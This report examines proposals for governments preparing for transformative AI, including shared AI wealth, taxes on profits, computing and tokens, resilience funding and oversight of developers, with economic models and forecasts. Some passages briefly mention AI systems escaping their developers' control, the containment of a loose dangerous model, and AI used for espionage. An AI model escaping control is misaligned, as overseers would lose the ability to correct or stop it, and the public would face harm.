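# Preparing governments for transformative AI: proposals for wealth sharing, resilience funding and oversight

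## What governments are being asked to prepare for

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence that could change the economy and society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. For several years researchers, AI companies, legislators, economists and campaigners have proposed ways for governments to prepare for it, and in 2026 the proposals became far more detailed. Some would share the wealth that AI creates. Others would fund defences against the attacks and accidents that AI makes more likely, or give public bodies the power to test the most capable systems and stop the dangerous ones. Most of the detailed proposals are American and addressed to the federal government.

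"Transformative" describes AI's effect, while "superintelligence" describes its ability. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, uses "superintelligence" for AI systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans have AI to help them, according to The Decoder's *Less work, equal pay*. This is a demanding standard, because it means that adding a person no longer improves the system's results. No such system existed in April, as Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Suggests Electric Grid, Safety Net Spending in AI Era* (2026) noted. OpenAI's rival Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, worries in its *Economic Policy Framework* (2026) about AI becoming a general substitute for human labour. A system could do that without outperforming the smartest humans, as long as it did most jobs acceptably at a lower price than a person.

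### How far AI has come, and how far forecasters disagree

In April 2026 OpenAI said the most capable systems could handle tasks that take people hours, up from minutes a few years earlier. By September its chief global affairs officer, Chris Lehane (2026), wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* that its AI agents could do some research tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. He added that AI systems do not yet build their own successors without human direction. Anthropic reports that in late 2025 it disrupted the first known AI-orchestrated espionage campaign, and that its model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of unknown vulnerabilities in major operating systems, browsers and open-source software. These claims all come from companies describing their own products.

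The labour market has changed much less. Fortune (2026) reported that the American unemployment rate was 4.3% in early June. Anthropic cites American evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. That slowdown is meaningful, but it is far from mass unemployment.

Nobody knows how AI will change the economy, and forecasts differ widely. Anthropic's framework cites the economist Daron Acemoglu on a future of modest growth, and Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh on scenarios in which output doubles while wages collapse. Plan A, a proposal, is more extreme still, and its assumptions include 50% economic growth in 2032. In Windfall Trust's *Brief #14*, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind doubts that figure and doubts that AI will spread so fast, while Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch welcomes Plan A as the most accelerationist plan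 anyone has yet set out in detail.

Individual forecasters also change their predictions. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. A year later he suggested that when AI takes over 90% of a job, the remaining 10% expands to fill the worker's day, and the worker produces about ten times as much (Fortune, 2026). In June he returned to his earlier warning. His forecast runs to 2030, so an unemployment rate of 4.3% neither refutes nor supports it.

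OpenAI has sorted views on how AI will develop into two schools. One treats AI as a "normal technology", like the printing press or the internet, to which society will have time to adapt using the usual policy tools. The other expects superintelligence. Anthropic draws a further distinction, which matters more for designing benefits, between temporary job losses and a lasting fall in demand for human work. Support that ends after two years would suit a temporary shock but fail people in a lasting decline, and nobody can tell at the start which one has begun.

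### Wages, profits and rent

The labour share is the part of a country's income that people receive for working. The rest, called capital income, goes to the owners of companies, land, machines and other assets. If a country produces 100 units of income a year and workers receive 60 of them, the labour share is 60%. If AI then doubles output to 200 and total pay stays at 60, the labour share drops to 30%, which could happen without anyone losing a job. For this reason Anthropic wants governments to watch the labour share alongside the unemployment rate.

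A falling labour share would matter less if everyone owned a similar amount of capital. In the United States, the richest tenth own 93% of all equities, according to the magazine editor Nathan Gardels in *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age*.

Economists use "rent" to mean the part of a payment above what the recipient would have needed to supply the work, land or capital at all. If one company owns a model that no competitor can match, it can charge far more than it needs to cover its costs and reward its investors for their risk, and the excess is rent. People who design taxes are interested in rent because a government can, in principle, take some of it without making the activity unprofitable. In practice, it is hard to tell rent from the reward for a risky investment that happened to succeed.

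Governments can share capital income at two points. Redistribution taxes income after people have earned it and transfers the money to others. Pre-distribution spreads ownership beforehand, for example by giving each child an account that holds shares, so that more people receive the income. Pre-distribution has to start early because an account opened in the year of a mass layoff has had no time to grow.

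### Three problems, and one imagined case

Each group of proposals addresses a different problem. Wealth sharing addresses unequal gains, since AI could make a country much richer while most of the new income goes to a few owners. Resilience funding addresses attacks and accidents. Resilience here means a society's capacity to withstand, limit and recover from harm that people do with AI or that AI systems do themselves, whoever built the system. Oversight addresses the lack of public control over developers, since in most places no public body can stop them from releasing a dangerous model. Lehane concedes that frontier laboratories, the companies that train the most capable models, today largely set their own rules for managing the gravest risks.

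An AI model might process invoices, insurance claims and routine letters for a few dollars a month. A gang of extortionists could use the same model to find an unpatched flaw in a hospital's records system, because both uses rely on its skill with software.

A public fund that owns shares in AI companies would pay the laid-off claims clerk a dividend, but the hospital's records would stay locked. Money for security engineers and backups might have saved the hospital, but it would not help the clerk, and the developer could release a stronger model next year that helps with something no software patch can fix, such as a pathogen. If an agency tested the model before release and made the developer block its use for hacking, the hospital would be safe from that model. The clerk would still lose the job, because the agency would have no reason to stop a harmless model from processing invoices.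 And sooner or later, a developer beyond the agency's reach will publish a model that is equally good at finding security flaws and is open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and alter its trained parameters. Lehane writes that open models and models from around the world will increasingly approach today's frontier.

The measures can help one another. An agency's test results would show hospitals what to patch, and a delayed release would give them time to do it. The measures can also conflict, since a state that depends on AI dividends has a reason to let a profitable release go ahead. No one has to accept all three. Someone who thinks mass job loss is unlikely can support the security engineers and the tests but not the fund.

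### From the Windfall Clause to the papers of 2026

The early proposals dealt mainly with wealth. *The Windfall Clause* (2019) proposed that AI companies voluntarily promise in advance to donate a significant part of any extremely large future profits. It defined these as profits that a firm could not earn without fundamental, economically transformative breakthroughs in AI. The paper offered the idea to stimulate debate, not as a complete solution.

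In his March 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, predicted that computer programs would read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, do assembly-line work within ten, and do almost everything in the decades after that. He wrote in the opening (reprinted by the Lifeboat Foundation) that power would shift further from labour to capital, and that most people would end up worse off unless policy changed. He proposed taxing companies and land, which shifted the question from voluntary commitments by companies to requirements set by governments. *Democratising AI* (2023) treated the Windfall Clause as a middle way among several methods of spreading AI profits, and reported a concern that taxes alone might fall short if a few laboratories monopolised the windfall.

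The 2026 proposals are longer than the earlier ones and cover the dangers of AI as well as the distribution of its gains. In January Amodei warned in an essay, "The Adolescence of Technology", of a lasting underclass of unemployed or very low-paid workers. OpenAI released "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age" on 6 April, and Anthropic published two frameworks on 10 June. On 9 September Lehane called for mandatory national safety rules and asked Congress to act before it adjourned. Meanwhile the Windfall Trust, an organisation that wants the gains from AI shared broadly, began to catalogue the economic proposals because, according to its *Introducing the Windfall Policy Atlas*, governments have no plan for large-scale job displacement.

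### OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's frameworks

OpenAI's paper and Anthropic's pair of frameworks each touch all three problems, though they divide the ground differently.

| Problem | OpenAI, April 2026 | Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal gains | Most of the "open economy" half | *Economic Policy Framework* |
| Attacks and accidents | Part of the "resilient society" half | *Advanced AI Framework*, Part 2 |
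| Developers whom no public body can stop | Part of the "resilient society" half | *Advanced AI Framework*, Part 1 |

OpenAI's paper, about a dozen pages long, compares the coming change with the Progressive Era and the New Deal, when American governments built new institutions for an industrial economy. Its three principles are to share prosperity broadly, mitigate risks, and give people wide access to AI and a say over it. *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy*, a summary for OpenAI's newsletter, lists eleven ideas for an open economy and nine for a resilient society. The economic ideas include a public wealth fund and new taxes, but also faster construction of the electricity grid. The resilience ideas include defences, such as plans for containing a dangerous model that is already loose, and oversight, such as audits and incident reports. None of the nine, as summarised, would give a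 public body the power to forbid a model's release.

OpenAI presents the paper as a starting point for discussion, calls its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory", and leaves large questions open, including how to finance the fund. According to the page that accompanies the paper, *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (OpenAI, 2026), the company had received more than 400 responses by 9 June and was choosing whom to fund for further work, with grants of up to $100,000 each. Some of the ideas have since moved closer to company policy. In its public policy agenda of 3 June, OpenAI (2026) commits to working with policymakers on an economic programme that "contemplates" public wealth funds, tax reform and adaptive safety nets. The agenda uses stronger language for the state safety laws that OpenAI supports by name.

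Anthropic split its proposals into two documents, which its *Policy on the AI Exponential* introduces as "two sides of the same challenge". The *Advanced AI Framework* (Anthropic, 2026) separates the duties of the largest developers from investments that governments, industry and civil society would have to make together. It treats the investments separately because stockpiles, disease surveillance and hardened infrastructure take years to build and cannot be improvised in a crisis, and because they protect people against threats from any source, including natural epidemics. The part on investments covers biological and cyber threats in detail but offers only a few research directions for AI systems that escape their developers' control, because, Anthropic says, that agenda is less mature.

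The *Economic Policy Framework* begins with what Anthropic thinks governments need in any future: better statistics on AI and work, a small unit to interpret them, and benefit systems that can pay out quickly. It then sets out measures in three tiers, for unemployment of about 5%, about 10%, and above any historical peak. Anthropic expects to phase out some measures from the lower tiers if conditions approach the highest one, because help that ties income to a job could do harm in an economy with few jobs. Anthropic is less confident about the higher tiers, and for the highest it names candidate taxes and ways of sharing the revenue but is "not yet ready to advocate specific policies".

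Neither company's text has legal force. Both focus mainly on the United States, though OpenAI writes that the solutions must ultimately be global and Anthropic invites other countries to adapt its frameworks. Anthropic has pledged more money than OpenAI, with $200 million for research on economic policies and $150 million for a fellowship programme. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* also concedes that AI may develop so fast that some of its economic proposals become inadequate before any government can carry them out.

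## The arguments for sharing AI wealth

People who want governments to share the wealth from AI give four main reasons. AI may replace human labour so widely that wages fall and income goes to whoever owns the machines. AI companies built their models from public research and ordinary people's writing, so the public has a claim on the profits. A government that no longer needs its people's work or taxes may stop looking after them. And a country will find it easier to agree on sharing before anyone knows who the winners are.

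### What would make wages fall

According to the substitution argument, if AI becomes able to do most of the work that people do, employers will refuse to pay a person more than a machine would cost, and the money once paid as wages will go to the machines' owners. That limit on pay is open to doubt, because machines have been taking over human tasks for two centuries and wages have risen.

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models the automation of work on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can perform every task a human can. The model divides all work into small tasks and ranks them by how much computing a machine needs to do each one. People can do every task, but machines can do only those below a certain threshold, which rises every year as computing improves.

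The tasks complement one another, so a surplus of one cannot easily make up for a shortage of another. A clinic that can read a thousand scans an hour still needs someone to set broken arms, and as scans get cheaper, setting arms becomes more valuable. Automation can therefore raise wages. But each advance leaves fewer tasks that only people can do. At some point those tasks no longer employ everyone who wants work, the rest must compete with machines, and the wage drops to what a machine would earn for the same work. This can happen while some tasks still require a person.

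Wages could ultimately rise or collapse, depending on whether the complexity of human work has a limit. It may have one, because the brain's computing power is finite. If there is a limit, machines eventually do everything and wages collapse, however much people save and invest. Without one, wages can rise forever if enough very hard tasks remain. Korinek and Suh simulated four scenarios.

| Scenario | How machines take over tasks | What happens to wages |
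|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, without end | Rise roughly in line with output, which grows about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks at once, then a long tail of hard ones | Collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

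Without a ceiling, wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment. Under Korinek and Suh's parameter values, the stock of machines can grow by 18% a year in the long run. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, their formulas give long-run wage growth of 2%. At 9% a year, wages grow by 18%, the fastest rate possible. At 15% a year, wage growth drops back to 6%, and above 18% a year wages collapse. The parameters are illustrative, so the exact percentages mean little, but the important pattern is that faster automation helps workers up to a point and then hurts them.

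The results also change when Korinek and Suh add more features of the real economy. If production needs something in fixed supply, such as minerals, and its owners receive a tenth of all income, wages peak after about ten years even under business as usual. If AI automates research as well as production, technology may improve so fast that wages soar along with output. Societies could also keep labour scarce by reserving some jobs for people, such as those of priests and judges. Widespread automation therefore leads to low wages only if it outpaces investment and faster research does not make up the difference.

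Daron Acemoglu, a 2024 Nobel laureate in economics, expects AI to have a far smaller economic effect. According to MIT Sloan, he began with studies suggesting that AI could replace or assist with nearly 20% of the tasks in the American labour market, and estimated that only about a quarter of these, or 5% of all tasks, would be profitable to automate. He then applied the productivity gains measured in real workplaces. In *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025), he concluded that AI would raise total factor productivity, the output an economy gets from given amounts of labour and capital, by no more than 0.66% over ten years. He thinks even this may be too high, because the early evidence came from tasks that are easy to learn, and his adjusted estimate is below 0.53%.

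The 0.66% figure implies an average gain of about 13% on each affected task. If AI could profitably do 30% of tasks instead of 5%, the same average gain would add up to about 4%, so the result depends heavily on the share of tasks, which Acemoglu estimated from studies of earlier systems. The 0.66% also leaves out gains from any new tasks that AI creates. Acemoglu has not ruled out a much larger effect. In June he told Fortune (2026) that productivity projections depend on whether AGI arrives. He doubts it will arrive soon, because current models fail where human judgment is most valuable. He disagrees with the AGI scenarios mainly about what AI will be able to do.

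### What the job figures show

Fortune (2026) reported in February that American statisticians had cut their estimate of the jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000, compared with 1.46 million in 2024. The economy nevertheless kept growing. Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist, calculates that productivity rose by about 2.7% in 2025, nearly double the average of the past decade, and believes AI is starting to raise productivity. One year of data is too little to establish that AI was the cause. Despite the hiring slowdown, unemployment was still low in June 2026.

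The clearest signs of harm are among young workers. Anthropic bases its claim that entry-level hiring is weak on "Canaries in the Coal Mine" (2025), a Stanford study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, and on a study by its own researchers. In an August 2026 update to the Stanford study, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen put employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed jobs at 19% below that of their peers. Acemoglu had said in May, according to Digital Today, that various studies had yet to show a clear effect of AI on employment rates or layoffs.

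These findings are compatible, because an employer can stop hiring juniors without firing anyone, and people in their early twenties in jobs exposed to AI are too small a group to change the national totals much. The findings offer the substitution argument early evidence that AI can replace some beginners, but they do not show whether automation will outpace investment across the whole economy.

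### Who would own the machines

Even if wages fell, the money might not go to the owners of capital, but most people would lose out either way. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) says that where bottlenecks are strong, such as legal requirements for building factories, most of the gains could go to people with the remaining scarce abilities. Similarly, Korinek and Suh found that when they allowed workers' skills to differ, a shrinking group of superstars earned more and more while most people's labour lost its value.

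In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Philip Trammell, an economist at Epoch AI, and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel revisit the economist Thomas Piketty's claim that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. They think he was wrong about the past. A worker can use only so many hammers, so as the rich accumulated them, each hammer earned less and labor became more valuable. Robots that could use the hammers themselves would end this correction. Capital could then accumulate without its returns falling much, and the gap between those who save a lot and those who save little would keep widening.

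Even within the richest tenth, American share ownership is concentrated at the top. Trammell and Patel report that the richest 1% of households own 54% of the public shares that households hold, the bottom half own 1%, and 42% of Americans owned no shares in 2022. The poorer half hold about half their wealth in property, usually a home, and a cheap house gains little value from automation. Privately held firms, which most savers cannot invest in, have grown from 8% of American corporate capital in 2000 to 19%. Trammell and Patel conclude that without a global and highly progressive tax on capital or the income from it, nearly everything would eventually belong to the people who were richest at the transition, or to their heirs. Their argument is about relative shares of wealth, and they do not predict mass poverty. They concede that wages might still be very high in absolute terms.

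The economist Brian Albrecht disputes how far capital's share of income would rise. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026), he accepts that it could go from its usual 30–40% to perhaps 70% or 80%. It would reach 100% only if machines were perfect substitutes for people or capital grew without limit. For capital to grow without limit, the return on one more machine must always exceed the share of its value that it loses each year plus the return that savers demand for waiting. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3%, machines must earn more than 33% a year forever. Rapid progress makes this harder, because better machines also make last year's obsolete.

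Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios assume that this condition holds. In their fully automated economy, capital earns 50% a year before depreciation, no matter how much of it there is. When they add scarce minerals, capital stops growing, as Albrecht would expect, but wages still collapse. His objection therefore weakens the prediction that owners will take everything, but it doesn't show that workers will be fine. If 70% of income went to capital, that would still be about twice the current share.

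Albrecht's stronger criticism of the tax is that people can respond by saving less, which leads companies to build fewer machines. Wages then fall, as long as workers still need machines to be productive. An international agreement would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but it could not make them save. Trammell and Patel agree that the tax would slow growth but think its benefits outweigh this.

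### A debt to everyone who wrote something

In *The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, Bernie Sanders, an independent senator from Vermont, argues that when a public resource generates wealth, the public should share in it. He writes that the companies built AI from generations of books, songs, journalism, computer code, scientific research and conversations, and took most of this without permission or payment. He therefore wants a public fund to hold half the stock of the largest AI companies. His argument does not depend on a forecast about wages.

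Hardly anyone disputes that AI companies trained their models on other people's work, and Sanders quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman saying much the same. It is harder to say who is owed for it. If the companies stole from writers and musicians, as Sanders puts it, they owe those writers and musicians, not people who never published anything. To justify a dividend for everyone, Sanders has to treat the material as common property, like the oil that funds Alaska's annual dividends. Unlike oil, however, a book is not used up when a company trains a model on it.

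Novelists and chemists also draw on inherited knowledge, and nobody asks them for half their earnings. Sanders could answer that AI companies are different because they use the material to compete on an enormous scale with the people who supplied it, and because a few firms collect the profits. That answer is reasonable, but it makes the inheritance argument depend partly on the substitution argument. The inheritance argument also doesn't show that the public's share should be half, since engineers, investors, chipmakers and power stations contributed to AI too.

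Sanders also writes that the wealth "must benefit humanity", yet his fund would pay Americans. A Kenyan journalist whose articles were used to train a model has the same claim as an American journalist. Congress answers to American voters and can tax only the companies within its reach. That explains why the United States would collect the money, but not why it should keep all of it. Public research is a better argument for a national fund, because taxpayers who paid for university laboratories have a claim that foreigners lack, although taxpayers in other countries also paid for research.

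People in poor countries may also need the money more. Trammell and Patel expect full automation to remove the main way those countries catch up, which is by importing machines and know-how that make their underused labour more productive. According to Anthropic, only 52% of the world's population has any social protection. The inheritance argument implies that at least part of the fund should go abroad.

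### Does cheap AI already pay the public back?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* replies that AI already benefits most Americans. The average balance in a 401(k), the standard American workplace retirement account, was 11% higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year earlier. AI tools can detect breast cancer earlier and more accurately, and conversational programs help young children learn languages. The history of railways offers some support for this view. Trammell and Patel note that most of the growth from railways went to people who could buy and sell goods more cheaply, and much less to the railways' owners. If AI works the same way, low prices could be worth more to the public than any dividend.

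But an average balance leaves out everyone without an account, and a few large accounts can raise it. Share prices also rise for reasons unrelated to AI. When Trammell and Patel wrote their essay, a worker could not buy a direct stake in xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, through a 401(k), although the sultan of Oman could.

Low prices also do little for someone who has lost an income. A laid-off clerk might get excellent legal advice for almost nothing and still be unable to pay the rent. Prices may rise, too, once a company has outlasted its rivals. Cheap AI is a good answer to the claim that the public gets nothing from AI, but the people who lose their jobs may not be the ones who gain most.

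### A state that can do without its people

Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine worry more about power than income. In *The Intelligence Curse*, they argue that governments and companies look after people because people make them money and can threaten their hold on power. A government builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax. If AI produced most of the revenue, that reason would disappear. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) extends the argument to the security forces and the legal system, where governments also depend on people AI might replace.

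Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from rentier states, which are funded by oil or minerals instead of taxes on their citizens. Many of these states neglect their people. In the Democratic Republic of Congo, which has enormous mineral wealth, an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024. But resource wealth does not always lead to neglect. Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned a little over $8,000 per person a year from resources between 1995 and 2014. Between 1971 and 2010, child deaths in Oman fell from 159 to 9 per thousand births, while infant deaths in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. *Position* (2026), a paper in favour of taxing the units of text that AI processes, lists Oman among the countries where most citizens live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with those figures.

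Norway, a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil, did better still. The Intelligence Curse cites Masi and Ricciuti (2019), who found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine argue that AI would be worse than oil, because oil runs out and an oil state still needs people to run it, while an AI state might not. They add that automated surveillance and drones could make revolt hopeless. If they are right, Norway's experience may offer little reassurance to other established democracies.

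Trammell and Ho (2026) object in *Controlling the capital after AGI* that nearly every developed country already supports large numbers of people whose labour has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. This is good evidence that governments do not care only about productive people. It is weaker evidence about a country where hardly anyone works, because today's pensioners vote alongside working relatives who expect to grow old themselves.

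Trammell and Patel suggest that people could keep some bargaining power through their capacity to do damage, even if nobody needed their work. A commenter who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment* replied under their essay that this capacity would give a government a reason to treat a large, free population as a danger.

The power argument also weakens the case for some of the remedies. A government that depends on dividends from AI companies is itself a rentier state. People who fear that such a government will stop caring about them cannot rely on a monthly payment that it can cancel. Trammell and Ho explain that this is why some advocates want citizens to own and control the capital itself.

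### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

Suppose a lawyer and an electrician each earn 100. They know that AI will raise one income to 150 and cut the other to 30, but they don't know whose will rise. If they agree now to split the total, the agreement works as insurance, because each is certain to get 90. If they wait until they know the result, the winner has to give up 60 and gets nothing in return.

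The Windfall Clause's advance promises rest on the same reasoning, which should also appeal to sceptics. If Acemoglu is right about AI, a rule that applies only to enormous profits will never collect anything, so agreeing to it costs very little. *Position* argues, for a related reason, that governments should pass AI taxes early, while they still have an incentive to look after their citizens.

The insurance argument is stronger the less people know about whether they will gain or lose from AI. Workers know little about this. *Superintelligence Strategy* notes that the results will depend on how many tasks AI can take over, how well it does them and where the bottlenecks are. A nurse and a programmer therefore cannot be sure which of them will do better. Large shareholders in the leading AI companies know much more about their prospects. If Trammell and Patel are right, people who are already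 rich are the most likely to gain from full automation, and they have the least reason to agree to share the wealth.

The agreement also has to hold once the winners know who they are. OpenAI was originally structured to distribute its profits above a certain amount to the world. The Intelligence Curse describes how the company later moved to remove the limits on what it could keep. A law is harder to escape than a company's promise, but a later Congress can repeal it.

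### If the jobs survive

If most people keep their jobs, the power argument is much weaker, because governments would still depend on workers for revenue and companies would still need to hire them. The substitution argument narrows to a claim about who gets the gains. Trammell and Ho warn that capital's share of income could rise greatly even if many well-paid jobs remain. Acemoglu forecasts only modest productivity gains, but he also predicts that AI will widen the gap between capital and labour income. Such a shift towards capital would be a reason to spread ownership more widely, but not to replace wages.

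Sanders's argument still applies if no one loses a job to AI, because AI companies would still be profiting from other people's writing. But Sanders would have to explain why these companies owe more than everyone else who uses inherited knowledge, which is harder if they are not putting the original authors out of work. The case for insurance is the least affected. People buy fire insurance without expecting a fire, and a legislature that thinks mass unemployment is unlikely can still agree on what to do if it happens.

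## Taxes and pledges on AI profits, computing and automation

A government must collect some of AI's gains before it can share them, and today it gets most of its money from people who work. In the United States, labour provides about three quarters of federal tax revenue, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in about 36% of the total and the individual income tax another 49%, of which only about a fifth comes from business and investment income. AI could therefore shrink revenue just as more people need support. Korinek, who also co-wrote the AGI wage scenarios, discloses an unpaid position on Anthropic's Economic Advisory Council.

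### When software replaces a taxpayer

Suppose a company pays $100 in wages for work that an AI service could do for $40. American employers and workers each owe payroll tax of 7.65% on most wages. If the worker also pays an average of 10% in income tax, the federal government collects $25.30, and the work costs the company $107.65.

Switching to AI saves the company $67.65. If it keeps the saving as profit, it owes corporate tax at 21%, or $14.21. If a quarter of the AI supplier's $40 is profit, the supplier owes another $2.10. The government collects $16.31 in total, down by more than a third. This total depends on what the company does with its saving.

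| What happens | Federal tax collected |
|---|---|
| The worker keeps the job | $25.30 |
| AI does the work, and the company pays out its after-tax saving to shareholders who owe 15% on dividends | $24.32 |
| AI does the work, and the company keeps the saving | $16.31 |
| AI does the work, and the company passes the whole saving to customers through lower prices | $2.10 |

The federal government loses little if the money goes to shareholders who pay tax on it, but pension funds and charities generally don't. The government loses most when competition forces prices down, because it has no general consumption tax. The example leaves out state taxes and taxes paid by the AI supplier's staff. It also assumes that the worker stays unemployed. If she finds another job at the same pay, total revenue goes up.

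Faivre and Cen (2026) point out in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* that payroll taxes fund retirement and health care programmes, which would lose money if automation shrank payrolls, while more people came to depend on them. Employers also avoid their share of payroll tax when they replace a person with software, which gives them a small extra reason to do so.

### What a government could tax instead

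Governments could raise taxes they already have or create new ones aimed at AI.

| Tax | What the government taxes | What it discourages | How to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate profit tax | A company's revenue minus its costs | Investment, unless the company can deduct the full cost | Report the profit in a low-tax country |
| Capital gains tax | The rise in an asset's value, usually when the owner sells | Selling, and to some extent saving | Keep the asset and borrow against it |
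| Consumption tax | Household spending | Spending, and work, since wages buy less | Buy from sellers who evade the tax |
| Robot tax | Owning or operating automated machines | Automation | Classify the machine as ordinary equipment, or move it abroad |
| Compute tax | AI chips, data centres or computing time | Building and using computing capacity | Train and run models in another country |
| Token tax | The units of text or other output that an AI model processes or produces | Using AI | Run a model privately, where no seller counts the tokens |

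OpenAI's April paper favours higher taxes on corporate income and on the capital gains of the wealthiest taxpayers. Some proposals would collect a tax in shares instead of cash, which would make the government a part-owner of the companies.

The new taxes depend on definitions that companies can get around. Faivre and Cen ask whether a firm that adapts someone else's model counts as an AI developer, and whether electricity for a search engine counts as AI use when the searches later help to train a model. A token tax on purchased AI services would miss the computing that a developer uses to train its own models, and it might push large customers to build their own systems. A tax on rented computing time would favour companies that own their data centres. A tax on the electricity that data centres use would cover all of these cases, but it would also tax ordinary cloud storage. Faivre and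 Cen suggest applying the AI tax to any firm that markets its product as AI, which would at least discourage companies from exaggerating.

Governments have so far preferred to tax AI and automation through things they can measure easily. Virginia's legislators approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. South Korea's automation policy, often called the first robot tax, did not require officials to count robots because it worked through an investment tax credit.

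### Why economists prefer to tax rent

Suppose investors will put $100 into a data centre if they expect at least $110 back. If a project would return $150, the $40 above that minimum is rent. A 50% tax on the rent leaves the investors $130, so they still build. A second project would return $112, and the same tax on its $2 of rent leaves $111, which is still enough. But if the government instead charges $5 for the chips in each data centre, the second project returns only $107, so nobody builds it and the government collects nothing from it.

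A tax on inputs also changes how companies produce things. If it makes robots more expensive than a method that would otherwise cost more, companies will use that method, and the economy will get less from the same resources. This is why Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public finance in the age of AI*, oppose using robot and compute taxes as a main source of revenue while people still consume most of what the economy produces. They accept token taxes on households but would exempt businesses. A company would then pay no tax on software that replaces an insurance clerk, while someone asking a chatbot for recipes would still be taxed. Such a token tax is a narrow sales tax and would do nothing to slow automation.

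Rent is harder to tax in practice than in the example. In theory, a government can isolate it by letting companies deduct their whole investment at once while ending the deduction for interest. To avoid discouraging risky projects, the government would also have to share companies' losses as fully as it shares their gains. If ten start-ups each spend $10 million, and nine fail while one returns $110 million, the winner seems to have earned an enormous rent, but the ten together made only 10%. If the government taxes the winner heavily without sharing the other nine's losses, investors may not fund similar start-ups.

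Korinek and Lockwood expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue as wages lose importance. They show that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-time levy on existing wealth. With a 25% consumption tax, someone with $100 can buy $80 worth of goods and pay $20 in tax, so the equivalent rate on wages and existing wealth is 20%. As wages disappear, the part of the tax that falls on wealth still raises money whenever owners spend.

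Consumption taxes take a larger share of income from poorer people, because they spend more of what they earn. A government could offset this by giving everyone an equal payment from the revenue. It could also tax each person's income minus savings at rates that rise with spending. Neither measure would help much if AI systems ran companies and reinvested nearly everything, because there would be little human consumption to tax. For that scenario, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the AI systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best annual rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, commonly estimated at around 4%. A higher rate would give people more now but leave less capital to grow.

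### When a tax on automation makes sense

The case against taxing robots is weaker if the government cannot easily compensate the workers that robots replace. A robot tax can then protect those workers' wages by slowing automation, which may be worth some lost output.

In "Should Robots Be Taxed?" (2022), Joao Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles justify taxing robots while the current generation of routine workers, who are too far into their careers to change occupation, is still working. Younger people can choose other careers, so the best robot tax falls to zero once the older workers retire. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning also find a reason to tax robots when income taxes cannot fully repair the damage to wages. But they show that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality rises. The rate depends on how much one more robot would change wages, which may be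 very little after robots have transformed an industry.

A tax can also influence what engineers invent. Korinek and Lockwood cite work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz on using taxes to steer companies towards tools that make workers more productive instead of replacing them. This approach stops working once human labour loses most of its value, because the tools then have little left to improve. A temporary tax therefore suits a long transition in which many people still work. If AI automates most jobs within five years, the tax will probably arrive too late. If AI resembles earlier technologies, legislators will eventually need to end the tax, although the companies and workers it protects may want to keep it.

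### Taxing the software or the machines it runs on

Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, compare how well different taxes would reduce inequality over the long run. In their model, production needs both physical capital, such as chips and robots, and thinking, which people or AI can supply. Neither is much use without the other.

Taxis illustrate why this matters. Each taxi needs a car and a driver. If software could drive and be copied almost for free, drivers would soon far outnumber cars, and the fares would go to the car owners. A tax on drivers' earnings would then collect almost nothing. Growiec and colleagues expect the same across the economy after full automation, with AI software becoming abundant, chips and robots remaining scarce, and the share of income going to physical capital approaching 100%.

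A token tax may work well at first, because even fewer people own AI companies than own other kinds of capital. But its effect on inequality disappears in the long run, even if some essential tasks still require people. In that case, human work is the scarce input, and AI software also earns a shrinking share of income.

Two policies permanently reduce income inequality in the model: giving everyone income-producing assets, and taxing capital, including computing hardware, to fund a basic income that grows with capital income. Taxes on consumption, land and energy also help, but less reliably. Growiec and colleagues group the permits in Plan A with capital taxes. Under Plan A, governments would limit the number of robots and the amount of computing, auction permits to build them, and distribute the proceeds. Companies would pay before building anything, so they would have fewer chances to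 hide the income later.

Growiec and colleagues recommend taxing capital and Korinek and Lockwood warn against it, but the two papers examine different effects. Growiec and colleagues deliberately leave out the details of how people save and invest, so their model can show that a capital tax makes incomes more equal but not how many data centres it would prevent. They also assume that the owners of software earn roughly what it contributes to production. A company with an AI model nobody can match could charge much more, and a tax on its software would then keep raising money.

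### Compensating the people AI replaces

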